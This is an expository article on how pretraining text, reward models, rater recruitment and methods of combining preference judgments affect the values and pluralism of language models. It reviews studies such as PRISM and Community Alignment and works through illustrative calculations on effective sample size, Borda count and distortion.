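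Strict filtering doesn't necessarily shift the political balance of training text, even if it can. OLMo 3's developers used a broad web collection for most of pretraining and a more heavily filtered one at the end, and the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text was almost the same in both (1.8 and 1.7). All the pretraining collections also took similar positions on the eight issues, even though different institutions assembled them from mostly different documents. More institutions would not add much political variety if each one samples the same kind of web page. The similarity also limits what researchers can learn about the effect of training text by comparing existing models, since the text's political make-up barely varies.

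Secrecy about training data also limits this research. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares eight models' views on US Supreme Court cases with public opinion and with pretraining text. The researchers could examine the actual pretraining text of only two models, both OLMo, and used public collections as approximations for the other six.

### Reward models inherit values too

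The base model's values can enter the post-training formula twice, through the starting model π_ref and through the reward r. Although r is a separate term, developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model, so r can reflect that model's values as well as the raters' feedback.

Christian and colleagues tested this on ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They gave each model 54 variations of a request to name, in one word, the best or worst thing in the world, and recorded how it ranked 263 possible answers. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing. The differences were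 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring words concerned relationships and none concerned achievement or freedom. In the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

These reward models also differed in their preference data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When they varied the amount of data, overcoming the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more. That much data still did not close the gap between Llama and a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen. Another research team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more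 than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to preserve features of the base model and may have preserved its values too.

The controlled runs used small models that had already had some post-training, which might have caused the difference. But the purely pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to the words. The experiments are good evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models, but weaker evidence about the effect of training text, because Llama and Gemma differ in much besides their text and nobody has identified the documents behind the preference for "freedom" or "love". One-word answers are also very different from the answers people get from chatbots. But Christian and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Murthy and colleagues (2026) that found a similar pattern in other value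 trade-offs, with differences between base models that shrank during RLHF but did not disappear.

This inheritance is another source of concentration, which counting raters would not reveal. Five developers made the ten existing reward models, but they started from the model families of only two companies, Google and Meta. Even if a developer recruited a large and representative group of raters, its reward model would still inherit part of what Google or Meta had put into the base model.

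### Are pretrained models closer to the public?

If post-training moves a model away from the frequencies in its training text, the pretrained version might represent people better. The 2024 comparison by Sorensen and colleagues gives some support for this. It measures the distance between the distributions of a model's answers and people's answers, with zero meaning they are identical. On international survey questions, the distance from American answers rose after post-training from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. GPT-3's distance barely changed on these questions, and on a personality questionnaire it fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 exception because they could not confirm that the two GPT-3 models were a matching pair.

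Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, repeated the comparison with the newer models Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Across seven datasets, the post-trained model was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 cases, and the one exception involved random draws from an urn rather than human opinions. On the international survey questions, the divergence roughly tripled for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 (both from 0.09 to 0.27) and rose by about half for Llama 3.1 (from 0.11 to 0.16). The 2025 figures use the square of the earlier measure, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures, but the direction of change is the same.

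The pretrained models were closer to human answers than their post-trained versions, but they were still not close. In the 2024 study, human answers from the United States and Japan were only 0.26 apart, and every pretrained model was further than that from the American answers. Gemma's pretrained version was about equally far from Americans (0.36), Germans (0.35) and the Japanese (0.33), which suggests that some of its apparent closeness came from spreading its answers widely. A model that gives every option a similar probability will be moderately close to any population whose members disagree with each other, even if it has learned nothing about that population.

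Jo (2026) ran a rough test of this explanation in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, rescaling a small post-trained Llama model's answer probabilities with a single setting for all questions. The setting changes how evenly the probabilities are spread but not their order. The average distance from American survey answers fell from 0.22 to 0.17 (on another scale), and training on survey results brought it down to 0.13 on new questions. Some of the damage from post-training therefore seems to be overconfidence, which is easy to undo, while correcting the rest requires information about people.

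Pretrained models also often fail to give users a valid answer, a practical weakness that these comparisons leave out. When Sorensen, Newman and colleagues asked them survey questions without examples, the models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, and the researchers rescaled that half before comparing it with people's responses.

The more basic objection is that the people who write training text are not a sample of any population. Even Sorensen and colleagues' hypothesis concerns internet users, a narrower group than the public. A text may also report, quote or invent opinions that its author rejects. The left-leaning majority among political documents would be unusual in an electorate, though documents and voters are hard to compare. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that their four models matched educated and upper-class respondents better than others, and men better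 than women. This may be because such people write more of the training text, but all four models had gone through post-training, which could also explain the result.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that post-training usually moves a model's multiple-choice answers further from those of survey respondents, but it gives little reason to use a pretrained model as a stand-in for the public.

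### Knowing a view and expressing it

A model can have knowledge of a view, meaning that it describes the view accurately when asked, but rarely express that view when nobody asks for it. Knowledge of a view and the tendency to express it are both probabilities, but for different prompts. A view that makes up 1% of the answers to a neutral question may make up nearly all the answers to a request for the best case in its favour. The 4.6λ in the earlier example is the reward needed to change the default, and the model may not need any further training to present the view to a user who asks for it directly.

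Changing the prompt can bring out knowledge that a model's default answers don't show. GPT-3.5's score on the Egyptian survey rose from 47.1 to 50.2 when AlKhamissi and colleagues asked the questions in Arabic instead of English. In a separate test in English, it rose from 48.3 to 51.0 when they told the model to reason like an anthropologist about the respondent's background. The model was the same each time, so it must have had some relevant knowledge that the plain English prompt did not bring out. But the gains were small, and the scores remained far below those for Americans.

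Post-training can leave much of what a model has learned in place while reducing how much of it the model expresses. One test in *Spectrum Tuning* gave models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had them predict others. Gemma 3's top prediction was correct 42% of the time before post-training and 40% after. But the typical probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from 22% to less than 2% (geometric means, calculated from the reported losses). The post-trained model was almost as accurate but gave far less probability to answers other than its top prediction. Across all such tests of adapting to new examples, however, post-training reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in 7, so overconfidence isn't the only harm.

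The change of form that Lake and colleagues describe also affects how models present conflicting views. On yes-or-no questions where sources conflict, the pretrained version of Llama 2 usually took one side in each answer, while the chat version mostly presented both.

Direct questions are also a poor guide to defaults because post-trained models often give neutral answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to get around this by turning survey items into dilemmas. A question about the importance of religion, for example, becomes a choice between two workplace policies, and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to each. A model that gives a neutral answer when asked to rank religion against other concerns may still give one policy a much higher probability.

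If a model can express a view accurately but seldom does, a developer can change the prompt, add example answers or reward the view when it appears. If the knowledge is missing, as it seems to be for some of the rarely mentioned cultures in Li and colleagues' study, there are no accurate answers for a reward to reinforce, so somebody has to supply text or examples from the people concerned.

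## How a small or similar group of raters shapes what a model learns

When a model can express a view but seldom does, post-training can make the view more common only if raters reward responses that express it. Whether they do depends on how many raters there are and how the developer chose them.

With few raters, what a model learns depends heavily on who they happen to be. A second group of the same size, recruited in the same way, might have favoured different answers. Recruiting more people reduces this variation, which statisticians call variance. Selection bias arises when the recruiting favours people of one kind. Groups recruited that way tend to err in the same direction, so collecting more judgments from such people makes the result more precise but does not correct the error.

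To see the difference, suppose the hypothetical contractor that served ten competing companies draws its 500 raters at random from a pool in which 30% favour moderating social media, compared with 60% of the country's adults. The share among the 500 will usually be within four percentage points of 30%. If the contractor hires 50,000 people from the same pool, the share will usually be within 0.4 points of 30%, which is still about 30 points below the share among the country's adults.

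Ordinary tests of a reward model don't reveal a bias that its raters share, because developers usually test the model on comparisons held back from training, and these often come from the same raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about raters' emotional state, whose influence is of unknown size, but it applies to any shared bias. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model's scores closely predicted how often crowdworkers would prefer one answer to another. It adds that the scores also predict users' preferences if the crowdworkers represent those users well.

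### How much another judgment from the same rater adds

A thousand comparisons by one person reveal less about a population than one comparison each by a thousand people, because one person's tastes affect all of their choices. The effective sample size measures this loss. If every rater does the same amount of work, the usual formula in survey statistics is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

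where n is the total number of judgments, m is the number per rater, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. If ρ is 0, every judgment counts in full. If ρ is 1, each rater counts only once, however many judgments they make.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of comparisons and raters for three public datasets: HH, PRISM, and the paper's own Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, 3,603 raters made the comparisons, while the roughly 15,000 people Meta recruited for the project answered a separate survey. The table applies the formula to these counts. Both values of ρ are illustrative, not measured.

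| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | 1,140 | 10,800 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 10,000 | 23,200 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 31,600 | 142,500 |

HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM, but PRISM has the larger effective sample size whenever ρ is above about 0.004. If ρ is 0.1, an estimate of a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points with HH, one point with PRISM, and half a point with Community Alignment.

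Additional comparisons by the same raters soon add almost no independent information. As the number of comparisons per rater, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of raters divided by ρ, which is 1,150 for HH. If the 115 raters had made twice as many comparisons, the extra work would have been equivalent to fewer than four independent judgments. Splitting the original comparisons among twice as many raters would have raised the effective sample size to about 2,270.

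The assumption of equal workloads roughly fits PRISM and Community Alignment, where the median rater made 19 and 67 comparisons respectively, close to the averages. It doesn't fit HH. According to Anthropic's HH paper, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data when the company chose which crowdworkers to keep. If that proportion held for the whole dataset, HH would be equivalent to only about 310 independent judgments.

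The count of 115 raters is also uncertain. In a related Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 324 people tried to provoke harmful answers, and 115 of them completed a demographic survey. Zhang and colleagues' figure for HH may therefore count only survey respondents, and the true number of raters may be higher. With 324 raters and equal workloads, the effective sample size would be about 3,200.

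All these figures concern a single population average, such as the share of people who prefer a blunt answer to a cautious one. A reward model also learns many things on which raters hardly differ, such as whether an answer addresses the question. For those, 169,352 comparisons on varied prompts are worth far more than 1,140. The formula assumes raters are a random draw from the population, so it captures variance but not selection bias.

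The number of raters matters more directly for rare views. If 1% of the public holds a view, there is a 31% chance that none of 115 randomly chosen raters holds it. With 20 raters, the chance is 82%.

### Who chooses a model and who benefits

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded who gave each rating, so researchers can test how much the choice of raters matters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they sought samples that matched census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with quotas to give each world region a similar number of places, because Prolific's most active countries would otherwise have dominated. The full sample is varied, but it does not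 represent any one population, and it still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

Participants first described their background and values in a survey. They then held up to six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-scoring model. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted raters to apply their own standards.

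These standards differed most on subjective matters. Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and on average rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings of how important it was for an AI to reflect their values averaged 54 and varied widely.

Raters in this design also choose the topics. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region, and older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people. Background had only a modest influence on topic, though. Kirk and colleagues tested links between personal characteristics and topics, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Ratings also differed within clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

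Kirk and colleagues then ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, both overall and within particular groups. Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, LLaMA-7B fell seven places among those in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four places among those in the United States. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr-7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

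Another experiment shows variance and selection bias separately. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from the British and American samples and imposed each group's highest-rated model on everyone. They then measured how satisfied the wider population and the people outside the group would be with that model. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members drawn from the whole national sample. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 or over.

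Smaller mixed groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less, because small samples have higher variance. Selection bias appeared when group size was held at 100. In the American data, the models chosen by groups of 100 men served the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups. For any target level of average satisfaction, the men's choice was no more likely to reach it than the mixed group's choice, and for some levels it was less likely.

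The choices of all-white American groups seemed to satisfy the population as a whole slightly better than those of mixed groups, but they left non-white participants worse off. One possible reason is that white participants are the majority, and a more uniform group finds the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have concluded that the all-white groups were better.

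Even the most popular model in the American sample left many people dissatisfied, with only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four. Better recruitment can't solve that problem as long as everyone has to use the same model.

The groups in this experiment chose among finished models, all from 2023 and all instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change which model wins, but it does not measure how a model would differ if different people had trained it.

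### Training the same models on different people's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each participant read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All participants rated answers from the same set of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, so the groups' ratings could not differ merely because the groups had discussed different subjects. The prompts came from collections designed to expose harmful or biased behaviour. An uncensored model wrote the answers, and was sometimes instructed to respond as someone who believes in patriarchy or as an empathetic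 person.

The groups rated the answers differently, but the differences are smaller than they may look because the paper's percentages compare odds, not probabilities. For example, the paper says men found answers "18% less toxic". If a woman had an even chance of rating an answer as toxic, a comparable man's chance would be about 45%. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants.

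Ali and colleagues then used these ratings to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones without a separate reward model. Within each pair of groups, they used the same number of ratings from each, so that neither group's model had more data. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

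Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Those trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Within each pair, the models did not differ significantly on the quality they weren't trained on (emotional awareness, for the models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings).

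In another of the experiments, training on everyone's ratings for emotional awareness also lowered toxicity by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training therefore carries over from one quality to the other, but the differences between groups either do not carry over or carry over too weakly for this study to detect.

Black and conservative raters were more likely than others to rate an answer as emotionally aware. Models trained on their ratings may have learned a manner that these raters find considerate but GPT-4o-mini scores lower, so its scores don't show that these raters make a model less considerate. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 answers, and two people can't represent all the groups in the study. A fairer test would have had members of each group score the model trained on their own group's ratings.

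Another weakness is the small number of people in each group. The study had 138 Black participants and 208 who called themselves conservative or rather conservative. The result was consistent across the seven models, but for each group all seven learned from the same people's ratings, so the consistency doesn't show that a different 138 Black participants would have produced the same gap.

In this study, the rating scale affected toxicity about as much as the raters' gender did. Switching from men's to women's ratings changed toxicity by about 0.035, and converting everyone's five-point ratings to an agree-or-disagree scale changed it by 0.044.

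### What happens when developers remove disagreement

A developer can recruit a varied group of raters and then lose much of that variety when preparing the data. In Ali and colleagues' study, an average of three people rated each prompt-answer pair, and they disagreed on about 85% of the pairs. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained the seven models on each version, and compared the results with the untrained models.

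| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each item | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting and six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But the three methods also leave different amounts of data, which could produce a similar pattern, and the paper does not report how much data each one leaves.

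The small number of training items probably explains much of the poor result for full consensus. If ratings varied on 85% of the 1,761 items, only about 260 were unanimous. These would also tend to be the clearest cases, which may teach a model little about borderline ones.

Size is a weaker explanation for the other differences. Averaging, majority voting and keeping one rating all leave a single label per item, yet averaging did much better than the other two. It did almost as well as keeping every rating, with about a third as many labels. An average preserves some information about disagreement. Ratings of 1, 4 and 5 become 3, while keeping one rating could leave any of the three. Majority voting often has the same problem, because three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random. This would explain why voting did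 hardly better than keeping one person's rating.

DPO learns from pairs in which one answer has a higher rating than another, and versions with the same number of labels may have yielded different numbers of such pairs. An experiment that fixed the number of pairs would resolve this uncertainty.

The experiment also measured something narrower than pluralism. It found lower toxicity, as scored by one AI judge on prompts about gender, which is a practical reason not to discard disagreement among raters. But a model could become less toxic and still ignore a minority's views on what it should say.

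### How screening and guidelines narrow the group

Developers select raters for quality, which can also select for values. For HH, Anthropic invited only American workers with an advanced qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It had tried a wider, more international group, but informal checks suggested that their data was worse. Of the workers it invited, Anthropic kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges.

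Anthropic otherwise gave its raters unusual freedom. Its HH paper says that crowdworkers decided for themselves what was helpful or harmful, and that the company did not remove those who disagreed with others. On a sample of comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Still, a writing test probably favours educated people who are fluent in the dominant form of English, and their idea of a helpful answer may differ from other people's.

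OpenAI tested its InstructGPT contractors on how well they recognised harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Someone at OpenAI had to decide which responses showed sensitivity, so the test could favour people who shared the company's judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that a separate group who supplied no training data did so about 77% of the time. Such figures show that people apply similar standards, but not whether they do so because the task is clear or because they are alike.

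An agreement target puts more pressure on raters to judge as the research team does. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, used a test to select 70 raters from about 200 candidates. The research team wrote two guides to bring the raters' judgments closer to its own. It then checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if the team agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels.

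Suppose one comparison in five depends on a contested value. A careful rater who takes the opposite side from the research team on all of those will agree with the team 80% of the time, so a batch of that rater's work fails. A rater who shares the team's values but makes a careless mistake in one comparison out of fifteen agrees 93% of the time and passes. The group can become narrower even if no raters leave, because they can learn to give the answers the team accepts. *Safe RLHF* itself warns that aiming for complete agreement could introduce the research team's biases.

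Developers need some quality control because raters misread instructions, click the wrong button or rush. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving suspicious patterns of answers, such as the same rating on all five qualities. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish such mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If that is typical, developers who treat all disagreement as error remove more opinion than error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to tell the two apart.

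Screening raters by personal characteristics is unlikely to make feedback more consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined whether demographic, psychological or behavioural traits predict which raters are inconsistent, using PRISM and another dataset. The links were too weak and unstable to justify excluding anyone or giving their ratings less weight. Inconsistency seemed to depend more on the combination of rater and topic.

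Whether a narrow group of raters is a problem depends on their role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three. If raters only extend the designers' judgment, it makes sense to hire people who resemble the designers. If raters supply evidence that the designers lack, a narrow group leaves some of that evidence out. If raters have the authority to help decide how a model behaves, excluding people is unfair in itself. A 90% agreement target suits the first role but is hard to reconcile with pluralistic alignment.

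### Why demographic balance does not guarantee balance of values

The most visible way to correct a narrow group of raters is to match it to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. Rater groups often differ considerably from the population on these traits. In *LaMDA* (2022), a report on a Google chatbot, 77% of the American raters who judged safety had a college degree and only 4% were 65 or older. Google acknowledged in the report that its crowdworkers might not reflect its users.

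Matching raters to the public on age, gender and ethnicity balances their values only to the extent that values correlate with those traits. Suppose that 30% of the public distrusts technology companies, and that 80% of this group wants chatbots to avoid politics, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 52% of the public wants chatbots to avoid politics. Suppose also that people in this group rarely sign up to rate chatbots, so they make up only 5% of a panel that matches the census on all three traits. Only 42% of that panel would want chatbots to avoid politics, and hiring more people under the same quotas would not close the gap.

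People within the same demographic group also disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group in their study using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A handful of people therefore can't reliably represent their group, and a developer who fills a quota with the members who are easiest to recruit may select only one part of it.

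In some tasks, demographics hardly predict people's choices. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the better of two actions in a range of scenarios, with ten raters for each scenario. The recorded demographic groups chose actions that displayed a given trait at similar rates, so different quotas for these groups would have changed the overall result very little. The choices may have been widely shared, but similar group averages can also hide large differences between individuals, which demographic quotas would not balance.

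Demographic balance is still useful where groups differ, as they did over toxicity and emotional awareness. PRISM's British and American samples roughly match the census, but everyone in them had chosen to join Prolific and spend about 70 minutes talking to chatbots for £9 an hour. To find out whether such people hold typical values, a developer has to ask them questions from a national survey and compare their answers with the survey's results.

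## How merging many judgments into one score drops minority views

Even if a developer's raters match the public in demographics and values, the developer still has to combine their judgments. The usual reward model combines them into a single score per answer for everybody, which can erase disagreement that the raters expressed clearly.

Suppose a country consists of two equal groups, and raters compare two answers, A and B, to a question about moderating social media. People in the first group choose A with probability 0.8, and people in the second choose it with probability 0.2. In a representative sample, A wins 50% of comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for A and B are equal, as they would be if the whole country were undecided. Because the rewards are equal, the optimisation step doesn't change the model's odds of giving A rather than B. A model that learned from its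 pretraining text to give A 90% of the time therefore continues to do so, although half the country mostly prefers B.

Now suppose that 90% of the raters come from the first group. A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons, and its lead in reward is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. From an even start, the trained model gives A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1.05/λ))

This is 74% with λ at 1, the same as the raters' split, and about 98.5% with λ at 0.25. With λ at 0.25, 79% of the time people in the first group get the answer they would have chosen, compared with 21% for people in the second group.

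A fair sample prevents this only if the groups are balanced. If the first group makes up 60% of both the country and the raters, A wins 56% of comparisons and leads by only 0.24 in reward. With λ at 0.1, the model still gives A about 92% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that flaws in how developers combine feedback can look minor in the reward model but grow during optimisation.

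Majority voting widens the gap further. Many developers collect several judgments on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. With three raters from the skewed sample, A is recorded as the winner 83% of the time instead of 74%, and its lead rises to 1.6. More raters per pair would push A's share of wins towards 100%, so collecting extra judgments can make the minority less visible.

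### The voting rule inside a reward model

Most prompts have many possible answers, and with more than two it is harder to see what a single score rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied this using hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they received. They proved that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that it beats a randomly chosen alternative.

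The proof is short. With the best-fitting scores, the formula predicts as many wins for each answer y as it actually had:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

Here z is a randomly chosen alternative and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley-Terry formula. The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models have to generalise from a few comparisons per prompt, so their scores match the Borda ranking only roughly.

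Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people strongly want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three groups of equal size. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium gets the highest Borda score.

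The size of this effect depends on how consistently people choose. If everyone always picks the summary they value more, the medium summary wins two-thirds of its comparisons with either alternative. If they choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, it wins only 50.3% of them, which would hardly change a model unless λ were very small.

This tendency isn't always bad for pluralism. An answer that sets out both sides fairly may be acceptable to nearly everyone, and Borda count would reward it. But Borda count would equally reward an answer that avoids the question, if nobody much minds the evasion.

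Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the scores rank answers in the same order as average utility if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. The ranking is therefore more likely to go wrong when some answers divide people much more than others, as answers to political questions often do.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can vote against B even when they like the other option less. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard this as a weakness of RLHF, although a paid rater who never learns which model the data will train has little reason to try it.

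### Strength of preference

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60% of people favour A by 0.1 on a scale of utility, and 40% favour B by 1. B has the higher average utility, by 0.34. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with their utilities multiplied by a scale β, A wins with probability

0.6 × σ(0.1β) + 0.4 × σ(−β)

At β = 1, A wins about 42% of comparisons, so B gets the higher score. At β = 30, A wins about 57% and gets the higher score. When people choose inconsistently (low β), those who hardly care vote almost at random, and their votes largely cancel out. As people choose more consistently, a weak preference counts for nearly as much as a strong one.

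In this example the reversal happens at a β of about 16, where raters are almost perfectly consistent. In a closer case, it can also happen with ordinary raters. Suppose 60% favour A by 0.3 and 40% favour B by 0.6. Suppose also that β is about 4.6, so raters choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. A then wins just over half of the comparisons, although B has the higher average utility.

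Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the American federal grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The students who need the money lose far more than the others gain. No algorithm can reliably correct this from anonymous comparisons, because weak and strong preferences can produce exactly the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to strong preferences can also be dangerous, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

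Raters could supply some of the missing information if developers asked for it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that comparisons also leave out the reasons for a choice and do not let raters separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) considers every answer that a majority of people support, not only the top one. The gaps between the leading answers then shrink considerably, so picking a single winner makes that answer look more dominant than it is.

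### How much average utility a method can lose

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes a standard argument from economics for judging collective choices by average utility and applies it to RLHF. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that society's preferences must follow the sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold: individuals and society both choose consistently under uncertainty, society treats people alike, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.

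Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a training method can fall short of this standard. They define distortion as

highest average utility that any allowed model could reach / average utility of the trained model

and take the worst case over all possible populations, with unlimited comparisons. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and "allowed" means within a given KL divergence of the starting model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the utility they could have had.

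If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at the same small amount. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers splits the raters evenly, so even unlimited comparisons can't reveal which answer the minority values so highly.

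An alternative to RLHF called Nash learning achieves this best possible guarantee. It does without scores and trains the model so that no other allowed model would win more than half of the comparisons against it. RLHF does worse, and so does DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. For large β, the worst-case distortions are roughly:

| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
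| No limit on how far the model moves | Between β and β²/4 | β/2 |
| KL limit, with the two answers in each pair drawn independently | Grows at least exponentially with β | β/2 |
| KL limit, with some answers paired more often than chance | No upper bound | β/2 |

These are worst cases, and nobody has measured the distortion of a deployed chatbot. Average utility is also a weak test of pluralism, as Gölz and colleagues acknowledge. In the skewed sample where A wins 74% of comparisons, Nash learning without a KL limit would always give A, which is worse for the second group than RLHF with λ at 0.25.

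### Why the choice of pairs matters

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers raters compare it with, so whoever selects the pairs influences the result. The exponential figure for RLHF comes from an example in which the choice of pairs has this effect. The numbers here illustrate that example with β = 4.6.

Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, and nearly every comparison is between C and one of the other two. Of the raters, 96% value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% want only B. B beats C in 4.9% of their comparisons and A beats C in 4.6%, so B gets a slightly higher score than A. If another model wrote C and the model being trained almost never produces it, training can only shift the model between A and B, and with a weak KL penalty it shifts the model to B. A's average utility is five times as high as B's, and A would have won 70% of direct comparisons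 with B, but raters rarely saw the two together.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each option, then calculated Borda counts while varying how often each option appeared in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the appearances from some options to others was enough to change the ranking. The values were estimated from survey answers, and no model was involved, but the result suggests that the problem is fairly common and does not require a contrived population.

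Language models also complicate scoring because they often write the same answer in several wordings. If eight of ten candidate responses oppose moderation in slightly different words, any other response is compared mostly with that one position. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-duplicates can change the scores even when nobody's preferences have changed.

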